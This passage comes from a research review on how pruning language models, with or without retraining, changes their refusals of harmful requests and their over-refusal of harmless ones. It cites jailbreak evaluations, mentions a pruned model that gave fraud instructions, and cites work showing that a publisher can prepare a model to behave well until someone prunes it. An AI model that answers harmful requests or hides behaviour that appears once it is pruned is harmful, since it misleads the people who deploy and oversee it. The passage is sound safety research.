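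Retraining can shrink this distance or increase it. Next-token loss pulls predictions towards the training text, wherever they start. Suppose a dense model declines a certain request 90% of the time, and enough retraining on some text would bring any version of it to 50%. With only two outcomes, total variation is just the difference between the probabilities:

| Pruned model | Declines after pruning | Distance before retraining | Distance after retraining |
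|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly damaged | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Heavily damaged | 20% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The same retraining moves the first model further from the dense model and the second closer to it. Distillation from the dense model would aim for 90% and could bring both closer, if the distillation prompts include such requests.

Zhang's results on image models fit this account. Zhang pruned a vision transformer with Wanda, then trained it for two passes over a large image dataset, using either the correct labels or the dense model's predictions. Zhang also trained an unpruned model on the correct labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the dense model's predictions.

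| Model | KL | Same top answer as dense | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Not pruned, trained on labels | 0.75 | 90.0% | 0.89 |
| 30% pruned, trained on labels | 0.72 | 90.6% | 0.89 |
| 70% pruned, trained on labels | 0.72 | 87.8% | 0.86 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.15 | 90.7% | 0.75 |
| 90% pruned, trained on labels | 1.46 | 65.1% | 0.59 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 1.03 | 67.0% | 0.52 |

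Up to 70% sparsity, models trained on labels ended up about equally far from the dense model regardless of how many weights had been removed, so the training must account for most of that distance. Distillation left the 70% pruned model about five times closer to the dense model than label training did. At 90% sparsity, the pruning itself did much of the damage.

The KL gap exaggerates how differently the models behave. Most of it comes from overconfidence after label training, and the share of unchanged top answers differs by only about three points between the two 70% pruned models. The table includes no models pruned without retraining, so it can't show whether skipping retraining would have kept them closer to the original.

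In language models too, how far a retrained pruned model ends up from the original depends on what the retraining data covers. Dhoka and colleagues' dense Qwen model declined 51% of harmless prompts. A pruned version declined 52% after their longest retraining on the dense model's answers, with safety examples included, while a version retrained without safety examples declined 6%.

The argument that training-free pruning is safer is therefore strongest when a mask-only method removes few weights and the alternative is retraining on unrelated text. It is weakest when pruning has badly damaged the model and the alternative is distillation from the dense model on a broad set of prompts.

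### Is the damage easier to notice?

Felicio's measurements give the fifth premise some support. Pruning methods such as Wanda and SparseGPT shifted the gap between a model's two most likely tokens about as much as random noise of the same overall strength. Across all the compression methods, when the top two tokens were close, the shift went against the leading token about half the time. This looks like general disturbance rather than a consistent push towards a new behaviour.

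But random changes can still have a one-sided effect. If a model refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests, random changes could undo any of the 97 refusals but could correct only three failures. A behaviour that alignment training has made nearly universal will therefore tend to weaken. Felicio also used encyclopaedia text, exam questions and mathematics, not harmful requests, and warns that methods that change the same number of decisions may differ in how much damage those changes do.

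Pruning alone can also change a model's behaviour without making it less fluent. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, the pruned model understood language as well as before but refused far more often. That change was welcome, but pruning different weights could presumably weaken refusals while leaving the model just as fluent.

The premise is more plausible for heavy pruning, where retraining can hide damage that was obvious before. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes removing 87.5% of the experts from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The pruned model made generation errors on every input, but after distillation it translated reasonably well. Those errors would have kept anyone from deploying the pruned model by accident. The distilled model looks ready to use, although its translation scores are little evidence of what other abilities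 it lost.

But damage from pruning only serves as a warning if someone tests for it. The models that could no longer summarise an article or answer questions in Swahili had been pruned without retraining, and they still kept most of their multiple-choice accuracy.

### Inspection and repair

The speed of training-free pruning can help with safety. Pruning took Wagner and colleagues minutes, while LoRA retraining took them many hours, so a developer who skips retraining can try many masks and use the saved time for testing. An auditor with the dense model can also check that every surviving weight is unchanged, and can recompute the mask if given the calibration text and settings. To check a retrained model in the same way, the auditor would have to repeat the training.

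Because the remaining weights keep their values, part of the pruning can also be undone. Zhang used Wanda to prune the vision transformer to 70% sparsity without retraining. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang had already found a "circuit", a small set of the dense model's internal units that was enough to reproduce its decisions about that class. Restoring the weights that Wanda had removed from a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave to the right class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For pictures of alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after the repair.

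A developer might use the same approach to restore a lost refusal without training, but only after noticing the loss. The pruned models were also no easier to understand. Their circuits contained 15.6% to 15.9% of the units, compared with 15.0% in the dense model. The effects of removing a weight are hard to work out, even though the removed weights are easy to list.

A developer who neither restores weights nor retrains has few ways to recover lost behaviour. Dhoka and colleagues tried LinearPatch, the training-free correction for removed blocks. It restored some tool calling and structured output, but average retention across six skills was 13 to 28 percentage points lower than after retraining on an equal mixture of data. (They counted any score above the dense model's as 100%.) For refusals, preventing the loss may be more practical than reversing it. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning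 for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that chooses what to skip for each input while protecting the parts that matter for alignment. It kept refusal rates higher than ordinary dynamic pruning did with the same amount of compute.

Skipping retraining also does not protect against a dishonest publisher. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that a publisher can prepare a model to behave well until someone prunes it.

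### What would confirm or refute the argument?

A fair test would apply one mask to one dense chat model and compare four versions of the result: one with no further change, one with a closed-form correction, one retrained on general text and one distilled from the dense model. It would also include an unpruned model with the same retraining, as in Zhang's experiment, to separate the effects of training from those of pruning. The researchers would measure how often each version's decisions differ from the dense model's on harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and other behaviour the retraining data leaves out, counting lost refusals and new ones separately.

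The argument would be stronger if the pruned model without retraining matched the dense model's decisions more often than the retrained versions did, and if its ordinary benchmark scores fell whenever its safety behaviour got worse. It would be weaker if refusals disappeared while those scores stayed high, or if the distilled version stayed closer to the dense model even on kinds of request left out of its training. If a different calibration set reversed the result, the benefit would come from the choice of calibration text rather than from the lack of retraining.

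Researchers would have to compare pruning with and without retraining at equal sparsity and again at equal benchmark quality. The comparison at equal sparsity isolates the effect of retraining. But a developer who doesn't retrain usually has to keep more weights to reach the same quality, and those extra weights might also preserve refusals. Training-free pruning could therefore look worse at equal sparsity and better at equal quality.

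## Do refusals survive pruning without retraining?

Refusals often survive light pruning and sometimes become more common, but aligned models with half their weights removed usually answer harmful requests more often. The size of the change varies widely between models, even with the same method and sparsity.

### Light pruning of three chat models

The best-known result in favour of pruning comes from *Pruning for Protection*, in which Hasan, Rugina and Wang used Wanda to prune three chat models with 7 billion weights each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers and left the feed-forward layers unchanged.

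They wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and hate speech. They placed each task inside ten jailbreaks, some of which involved playing a character, which gave 2,250 prompts. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on 150 hand-labelled examples sorted every response into refused, incomplete or correct. Its labels matched the human labels on all 59 validation examples. An incomplete answer counted as a successful jailbreak, so a pruned model couldn't improve its score by producing nonsense.

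LLaMA-2 Chat refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, which refused least often before pruning, hardly changed.

Hasan and colleagues ran two further tests on LLaMA-2 Chat. In the first, they put harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into their jailbreaks. In the second, they used an automated attack to search for adversarial suffixes.

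| Sparsity | AdvBench prompts not refused, of 5,720 | Automated attacks that succeeded, of 10 | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 4 | 48.3% | 6.94 |
| 10% | 16 | 5 | 48.1% | 7.02 |
| 20% | 14 | 4 | 47.5% | 7.16 |
| 30% | 25 | 0 | 47.0% | 7.26 |

These tests add little evidence. In the best AdvBench result, the pruned model refused only seven more requests than the dense model. The automated attack failed on all ten requests at 30% sparsity but worked again on four of them at 40%, so the one good result may be luck.

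The explanation that Hasan and colleagues propose is regularisation: removing weak weights makes the model less tied to its training data, so it copes better with unusual prompts such as jailbreaks. They support this in three ways:

- Attention became more concentrated after pruning. The tokens of the harmful task directed more of their attention to one another and less to the surrounding jailbreak text, and this share peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did.
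- The pruned model found jailbreak text more surprising. For harmful tasks that both models found equally predictable, adding the jailbreak raised perplexity more in the pruned model.
- In linear regression with strongly correlated inputs, removing 30% of the weights with Wanda often lowered the error on new data.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The share of attention stayed at about 3% at every sparsity level, and nobody changed the attention directly to see whether refusals changed too. The regression gains were tiny (from 1.48 to 1.45 in one setting), and with noisier data the error sometimes rose. Hasan and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, so the pruned LLaMA-2 may have recognised jailbreaks better or simply declined more requests of every kind.

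### Losses at higher sparsity

A broader comparison from the same year, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), was less favourable to pruning. It tested three leading models with five compression methods on eight dimensions of trustworthiness, and found that pruning did more damage than 4-bit quantization. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites it as finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is much broader than refusal, so these results don't settle which method better preserves refusals.

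More direct evidence comes from models that take both pictures and text. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights from the language part of six such models of 7 to 11 billion weights. The calibration set contained only harmless pictures and instructions. The study tested each model on two collections of harmful prompts and used a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, to judge the responses. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses and the average score on two ordinary tests of understanding images and documents.

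| Model | Unsafe responses: dense → pruned | Ordinary score: dense → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% → 14.5% | 90.8 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% → 9.0% | 76.4 → 67.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% → 22.2% | 85.9 → 76.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% → 17.7% | 75.9 → 70.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% → 17.6% | 70.2 → 65.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% → 18.1% | 71.1 → 65.0 |

All six models became less safe. The three that were safest before pruning lost the most safety, whereas the safest model in Hasan and colleagues' experiments gained the most. Qwen2.5-VL is the most worrying case, because its ordinary score fell by only about two points while unsafe responses became almost eight times as common.

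The ordinary score was also a poor guide to which pruning method was safest. Li and colleagues compared Wanda, SparseGPT and SNIP on Qwen2.5-VL. SparseGPT led to the fewest unsafe responses, 3.1%, but its ordinary score of 87.3 was the lowest, slightly below Wanda's. SNIP, which uses gradients to score weights but doesn't train them, had the highest ordinary score, 88.7, but 6.4% of the model's responses were unsafe.

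With Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues also varied the sparsity:

| Sparsity with Wanda | Unsafe responses | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 85.9 |
| 40% | 10.7% | 82.8 |
| 50% | 22.2% | 76.1 |
| 50%, in the 2:4 pattern | 23.4% | 57.4 |
| 60% | 27.1% | 48.2 |

Unsafe responses rose most between 40% and 50% sparsity. The model scored almost 19 points lower on the ordinary tests with the 2:4 pattern than when zeros could be placed anywhere, but the share of unsafe responses barely changed.

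A small test on text-only models gave similar results. Li and colleagues pruned two chat models to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using ordinary instructions as the calibration text, and tested each on 100 AdvBench requests. Unsafe responses rose from 0% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama's accuracy on the yes-or-no test BoolQ was 82.2% before and after pruning.

The rise for Llama-3.1 is much larger than the three points Chhabra and Khalili found when they pruned Llama-3-8B in a similar way. The two experiments used different Llama versions and different scoring, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for Llama models in general.

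Other experiments also found fewer refusals at higher sparsity. Elluru, Singh and colleagues found that genuine refusals dropped sharply somewhere between 30% and 50% sparsity with Wanda (*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports similar thresholds for magnitude pruning of small models meant for phones and other devices. When Dhoka and colleagues removed whole blocks from four small chat models, refusal rates fell from 66–97% to 29–51%.

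A developer who finds no change at 30% sparsity can't assume that 50% will be nearly as safe, because refusals may drop sharply once pruning passes a threshold.

### Running fewer experts

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and better-controlled test, although it doesn't involve pruning in the strict sense. It made nine mixture-of-experts models use fewer experts for each token. Every expert stayed in memory, and the ones left out could differ from token to token, whereas permanent pruning makes a deleted expert unavailable for every token.

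They kept about two thirds of the experts that each model's router would normally pick. They gave each model 472 harmful requests, including versions wrapped in a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. Using the same requests before and after the change let them count how many responses changed in each direction. They also reran the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order. The share of harmful responses never changed by more than 2.75 percentage points in these reruns, which roughly indicates how much variation to expect by chance.

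Under the jailbreak, the share of harmful responses rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), by 9.5 in OLMoE and by 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points in all three. The other six models, including the largest (57 billion weights), showed no significant increase. Two of them, Moonlight and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, became safer, while GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, didn't change significantly.

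Whether a model rescales the chosen experts' weights to a fixed total may help explain this. Suppose a router gives four experts weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Without rescaling, dropping the last expert removes its contribution and lowers the total weight from 0.7 to 0.6, so the combined output also tends to shrink. All three models with a significant rise lack this rescaling, and none of the four models that rescale became significantly less safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other models without rescaling showed no significant rise.

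Potraghloo and colleagues also tested when the damage happens. When they used all the normal experts for the prompt and the first generated token, and fewer after that, at most 0.9 points of the increase remained. In one example, the full and reduced versions of Qwen1.5-MoE began their responses with the same token and diverged at the second. The full model declined to help post fake reviews of a rival bar, while the reduced one gave instructions. Refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model processes the prompt and begins its response, since a small disturbance at that point can change the rest of the response.

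Permanently removing experts can't spare the beginning of a response in this way. Potraghloo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that permanent compression also made mixture-of-experts models less safe, but their own figures aren't a sound basis for predicting the effect of deleting experts.

### Why pruning can push either way

A simple model helps explain why the same method makes some models safer and others less safe. Suppose a request produces a push towards refusing, $r$, and a push towards answering, $a$, and the model refuses when $r > a$. If pruning weakens the first push by a share $\alpha$ and the second by a share $\beta$, the pruned model refuses when

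$$(1-\alpha)\,r > (1-\beta)\,a \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{r}{a} > \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The dense model refuses a request when $r/a$ exceeds 1. If pruning weakens refusing by 10% and answering by 30%, this threshold falls to about 0.78, and the model refuses more requests. If pruning instead weakens refusing by 30% and answering by 10%, the threshold rises to about 1.29, and the model refuses fewer. The same threshold applies to harmless requests, so a pruned model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

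Real models are more complicated, but several experiments suggest that the two pushes depend partly on different weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights behind refusals by copying them from one model to another. They used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. For their larger test, on a pair of reasoning models, they chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

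| Weights copied into the model without safety training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |

The feed-forward weights carried over far more of the refusal behaviour, along with much of the over-refusal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because feed-forward matrices make up more than four-fifths of the weights in these models' blocks, but the gap is still large and appeared in both pairs of models.

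Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights of four neighbouring blocks at a time. The group with the strongest effect lay about a third of the way through the network and was the first choice in all six searches for the best combination, but on its own it produced only 13 refusals out of 100. Six of the seven groups together produced 64, and adding the last one reduced this to 61. Refusal is therefore concentrated in some parts of the network but not confined to one. Because the parts affect one another, the effect of removing several can't be predicted by adding up the effects of removing each one.

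These results fit an earlier finding by Hasan and colleagues. Neither removing 20% of the feed-forward weights nor removing 20% of all weights made LLaMA-2 Chat as resistant as pruning attention alone. If most of the refusal behaviour is in the feed-forward layers, pruning only the attention layers would leave it largely intact. But the experiments used different models, and showing that copied weights can bring refusals to a new model doesn't show which weights an existing model can lose and still refuse.

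Attention probably also matters. Li and colleagues effectively switched off single attention heads in their six dense models and measured how much the internal representations of harmful prompts changed. Models with larger total changes tended to lose more safety after pruning (a rank correlation of 0.89, though with only six models). Restoring more of the removed weights could also make a pruned model less safe, which suggests that some of those weights had worked against refusal.

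*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods of training models to refuse, using three models, and found that both the method and the architecture affect how a model computes refusals. Two models with equal refusal rates could therefore respond differently to the same pruning.

Pruning may also make the remaining weights less effective. Elluru and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights from the image encoders of two vision-language models and from the parts that connect those encoders to the language model. The most important components there mostly stayed the same, but the internal features they produced became weaker or pointed in different directions. It is uncertain whether the same change explains lost refusals, because the study used questions about ordinary pictures and did not prune the language model itself.

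### Choosing weights to make a model refuse more

If some weights push a model towards harmful answers, removing them should make it refuse more. Si, Li and colleagues tested this in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* by comparing how strongly each weight is involved in a model's unsafe and safe responses. They removed weights from the attention and feed-forward layers, a small group at a time, until about 3% of the model was gone. They used a search to keep the versions that best preserved safe responses while making unsafe ones less likely. They did no gradient training.

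Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The table gives the other main results, including those of a cruder version that removed 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass. A language model rated the helpfulness of responses to ordinary requests from 1 to 10.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests declined | Helpfulness |
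|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| About 3% removed, with search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The search almost eliminated unsafe responses, but over-refusal doubled. The harmless requests in this test were chosen to look suspicious, so over-refusal would probably be less common with everyday questions. Still, part of the drop in unsafe responses seems to come from a general shift towards refusing, as in the simple model above.

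The pruned model also resisted attacks better. Four automated jailbreak methods succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time against the dense model, and between 1% and 22% against the pruned one. Much of the change appeared at the start of the response, where pruning made the first token of an unsafe answer much less likely and typical refusal phrases more likely.

Si and colleagues found similar results on larger Mistral models with 12 and 23 billion weights, where over-refusal rose by about eight points. The trade-off didn't occur in a version of Llama-3 that later fine-tuning had made less safe. In that model, the method reduced unsafe responses from 20.2% to 3.7% and over-refusal from 43.0% to 24.3%.

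The effect of this kind of pruning depends on whether a model has learned to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also removed weights involved in harmful responses. Refusals became more common in models with alignment training and less common in models without it. When the researchers then disabled the refusal mechanism in several of the pruned models, the improvement disappeared in some, but others still gave fewer harmful responses, so pruning can make a model less harmful without relying entirely on refusals.

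These experiments show that removing very few weights can greatly change how often a model refuses, so sparsity alone is a poor measure of the risk. Because they targeted the weights behind harmful answers, which a developer pruning to save memory isn't looking for, they don't establish that ordinary pruning is safe.

### When a broken model looks safe

A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence can't give useful instructions for a crime, so it will score as very safe on a test that counts only harmful answers. The crude version of Mistral-7B above is partly an example, since its unsafe responses fell by half but its helpfulness score collapsed.

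The choice of measure can even reverse the result. Suppose a dense model and its pruned version each receive 100 harmful requests and respond as follows:

| Response | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70 | 50 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful answer | 30 | 20 |

Harmful answers fell from 30 to 20, but refusals also fell from 70 to 50, so whether the pruned model looks safer depends on which count is used. It does less harm at the moment, but it has lost some of its ability to refuse. If someone later repairs its fluency without restoring its refusals, many of the 30 incoherent responses could become harmful answers.

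The experiments above differ in how they treat incoherent text. Hasan and colleagues counted it as a successful jailbreak, so incoherence can't explain why LLaMA-2 Chat refused more at 20% sparsity, although it might explain some of the decline at 30%. Li and colleagues counted only responses that a classifier judged unsafe. At 60% sparsity, where Qwen2-VL's ordinary score dropped to 48.2, incoherent responses may have lowered the unsafe share.

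The clearest solution is to count the three kinds of response separately, as Elluru and colleagues did. The drop they measured in genuine refusals is more informative than a single safety score because it doesn't count failures to answer as refusals. They also built a test set that pairs each harmful input with a similar harmless one, which helps to distinguish a model that declines only harmful inputs from one that declines everything.

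Researchers can also check whether the responses make sense before they interpret a safety score. *Mask2Shield* (2026) deleted increasing shares of the feed-forward units from a model trained to resist attacks that remove its safety. A second language model judged whether each of 313 responses was valid. It judged all of them valid with up to 2% of the units deleted, 213 valid at 5%, and none valid at 10%. A low rate of harmful answers at 10% would therefore not be evidence of safety.

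Searching for refusal phrases can misclassify responses even when the text is coherent. When asked how to set up a fake investment scheme, the pruned Qwen2.5-VL generated a warning that fraud is illegal and unethical, followed by instructions for the scheme. Si and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if a classifier flagged it and it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. That list included the word "illegal", so their rule would have counted the fraud instructions as safe. They may therefore have underestimated the rate of unsafe responses for both the dense and pruned models.

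To check the automatic classifier's results for Qwen1.5-MoE, two people labelled the cases where its verdict had changed, without knowing which version of the model had written each response. Harmful responses rose by 13.6 points by their labels and 18.4 by the classifier's, so the classifier overstated the increase, but most of it was real.

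## What do direct comparisons of the two routes show?

Three studies measured safety-related behaviour both in models pruned without retraining and in models retrained after pruning. Their results conflict, largely because the retrained models also differed from the others in other ways.

### Four small models before and after retraining

Dhoka and colleagues come closest to a fair test of refusals, because they measured the same pruned models before and after retraining. They used ShortGPT's score to remove blocks from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights: 2 of 16 from Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose these cuts to cause serious but still measurable damage. When they tried removing four blocks from Llama, five of the six skills they tested fell to chance.

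Their refusal test used prompts from XSTest, a public collection whose harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained any of 27 phrases. One of the researchers labelled 240 responses by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and 92% of those labels matched the automatic ones.

Refusals fell from 66–97% of unsafe prompts to 29–51% after pruning, but some of this drop may be due to incoherent text, which counts as an answer under the phrase rule. The pruned Qwen model performed poorly in general. It wrote readable JSON, a common data format, for only 16% of the prompts that asked for it, and it never produced a readable tool call.

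They then retrained each pruned model with LoRA on a million tokens of the dense model's answers, split equally among their six pools of prompts. One pool mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They also tried other mixtures and the longer run of 4.48 million tokens.

With $r$ for the share of prompts refused, their balanced safety score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_{\text{unsafe}} + (1 - r_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

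The dense Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, so its score was (97 + 49) / 2 = 73%. After retraining on a mixture with no safety data, the pruned model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, for a score of (50 + 94) / 2 = 72%. Its retention was 72 / 73, or 0.99. The score barely changed because refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 47 points while unnecessary refusals fell by 45.

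The table compares versions of Qwen. Starred figures follow arithmetically from the published scores, to within about a point.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts declined | Balanced safety score | Average retention, six skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 97% | 51% | 73% | 100% |
| Pruned only | 29–51% | 12–34%* | 58%* | 27%* |
| Retrained, equal mixture | 99%* | 59% | 70%* | 62% |
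| Retrained, more data for the most damaged skills | 68%* | 9% | 80%* | 61% |
| Retrained, no safety data | 50% | 6% | 72% | 64% |
| Retrained for longer, equal mixture | 98%* | 52% | 73%* | 65% |

(The 29–51% is the range across all four pruned models. The averages count any skill above the dense score as 100%.)

The four retrained versions look interchangeable in the last column, and none of the differences in average retention that Dhoka and colleagues tested was statistically significant. Yet one version refuses nearly all unsafe prompts and another only half. The balanced score doesn't help a developer choose between them either. It ranks highest a model that answers about a third of the unsafe prompts, where the dense model answered 3%. (Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were actually harmful.)

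Retention also understates the damage from pruning, because it measures scores from zero when the floor is 50%. The pruned model's 58.4% is 80% of the dense model's 73%, but the pruned model kept only 37% of the dense model's advantage over the floor. This is calculated as (58.4 − 50) / (73 − 50).

The Qwen results are fairly favourable to retraining. Retraining with safety data restored refusals of unsafe prompts, along with the dense model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Retraining without safety data didn't restore refusals of unsafe prompts, but it can hardly have reduced them, since the pruned model refused at most 51% and the retrained one refused 50%. Refusals of harmless requests fell further, from at least 12% to 6%.

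The pattern was similar for SmolLM2, which refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones after retraining on the equal mixture, but 43% and 8% after retraining on one of the planned mixtures. The choice of data therefore affected refusals more than the decision to retrain.

### Longer retraining and lighter pruning

The longer run lowered SmolLM2's tool-calling retention from 0.93 to 0.77 and raised its mathematics retention from 0.15 to 0.34. The mathematics gain was larger than the tool-calling loss in retention but smaller in accuracy, because the dense model was much better at tool calling than at mathematics. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 6% to 13%, and tool-calling accuracy fell from about 64% to 53%. Average retention still rose, from 0.77 to 0.79.

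SmolLM2's refusals of unsafe prompts also seem to have fallen during the longer run, from 75% to about 67%, while OLMo's rose from about 79% to 83%. With only 100 unsafe prompts, chance could produce changes nearly this large. There is no sign here that longer retraining steadily reduces refusals, but the training data contained safety examples throughout.

LinearPatch trailed retraining by 13 to 28 points, but the comparison favours retraining because the retraining data included prompts written for most of the skills covered by the average score. Dhoka and colleagues don't report separate refusal rates for the patched models, so we can conclude little about the patch's effect on safety.

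A developer who doesn't want to retrain could remove fewer blocks. With one block removed and no retraining, Llama kept at least 75% of its score on every skill except mathematics, where it kept 35%. With two blocks removed and a million tokens of retraining, it kept 67% on instruction following, 38% on mathematics and at least 88% on the others. For this model, retraining roughly made up for removing one more block.

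The same approach failed on Qwen, where removing four of the 28 blocks instead of seven still left tool calling at zero and mathematics at 1%. A light cut can replace retraining only if the model tolerates it, which has to be tested for each model.

### Two larger models in UniComp

Von Rad and colleagues compared the routes on larger models and a much wider range of behaviour. For pruning without retraining, they used Wanda and SparseGPT to zero half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For pruning with retraining, they tested existing public models. For Llama, these were NVIDIA's two Minitron models, one with fewer layers ("Depth") and one that is narrower ("Width"). For Qwen, it was Low-Rank Clone, which combines a "soft" form of pruning with distillation on about 20 billion tokens.

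The table gives retention in percent. Each column averages several tests, apart from instruction following, which uses one.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 84 | 40 | 73 | 89 | 101 | 85 | 95 |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 86 | 48 | 88 | 92 | 101 | 71 | 82 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 47 | 49 | 71 | 86 | 69 | 62 |
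| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 | 61 | 45 | 54 | 84 | 75 | 70 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 90 | 79 | 84 | 94 | 77 | 58 | 108 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 93 | 76 | 69 | 97 | 78 | 67 | 105 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 57 | 91 | 96 | 72 | 124 | 95 |

The Llama rows appear to strongly support pruning without retraining. The retrained models score higher on knowledge but lower on safety, truthfulness and privacy. A developer who chose by knowledge score alone would pick Minitron-Width, which has the lowest safety score of the four.

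On Qwen, however, the training-free models also lost over a fifth of their safety score. Low-Rank Clone was only five or six points behind them on safety and had by far the best fairness score. Neither route is consistently better across the columns.

Von Rad and colleagues then tested whether overall performance predicts reliability. They ranked 17 combinations of model and method, including quantized ones, by how much performance each had kept, and compared this ranking with the ranking on each kind of reliability. The rank correlation was between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, but −0.04 for safety, so how much performance a model kept did not predict how much safety it kept.

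That result is a good reason to test safety separately, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. The 17 combinations come from two dense models. With 17 data points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison could miss a moderate relationship. The safety scores also have problems.

### What the safety score contains

The safety score averages retention on three tests: resistance to jailbreaks, sensible handling of harmless prompts that look dangerous (XSTest), and refusal of requests to misuse the model. The table gives the scores themselves in percent, where higher is better. The last column shows safety retention recalculated without the jailbreak test.

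| Model and method | Jailbreaks | XSTest | Misuse | Safety retention without jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dense | 87.0 | 57.0 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Wanda | 91.0 | 61.5 | 77.9 | 99 |
| SparseGPT | 87.1 | 63.0 | 80.1 | 101 |
| Minitron-Depth | 87.9 | 66.5 | 36.0 | 79 |
| Minitron-Width | 87.9 | 63.0 | 35.6 | 76 |
| Qwen, dense | 87.0 | 54.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Wanda | 35.0 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 95 |
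| SparseGPT | 35.0 | 56.5 | 81.9 | 97 |
| Low-Rank Clone | 35.0 | 46.5 | 81.2 | 88 |

After pruning with Wanda, Llama's average safety score was 101% of the dense model's, even though it refused fewer misuse requests. Its misuse refusal rate fell by nine points, a ratio of 0.90 to the dense model, but gains on the other two tests, with ratios of 1.05 and 1.08, offset the loss. The drop was much larger for the Minitron models, which refused well under half as many misuse requests as the dense Llama but still averaged about 85% of its safety score.

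Nearly all of Qwen's apparent loss comes from the jailbreak test, which is the least reliable of the three. An automatic classifier labelled the responses, and when von Rad and colleagues checked 13 of its labels by hand, they agreed with only eight. It made errors on unusual formats, such as answers without punctuation or with symbols in place of letters. On the misuse test, they agreed with all 13 labels they checked.

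Von Rad and colleagues advise caution about the absolute jailbreak rates but consider comparisons between models more reliable, because the same classifier judged every model. Using one classifier helps only partly, because some of the jailbreaks ask for an odd format that a pruned model may not produce if it has become worse at following instructions. The classifier would then make different mistakes on the pruned model than on the dense one.

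The jailbreak figures also contain some strange coincidences. All three compressed Qwen models in the table score 35.00%. The 2:4 versions made with Wanda and SparseGPT, which had lost much more knowledge and reasoning, both score 81.94%. Both dense models score 86.97%, which is also the dense Llama's score on the misuse test.

Von Rad and colleagues list 1,300 jailbreak prompts, but 86.97% doesn't correspond to a whole number of them, since 1,130 would be 86.92% and 1,131 would be 87.00%. They may have left out some prompts or averaged over groups, but neither would easily explain the repeated values. Some of these figures could be recording errors.

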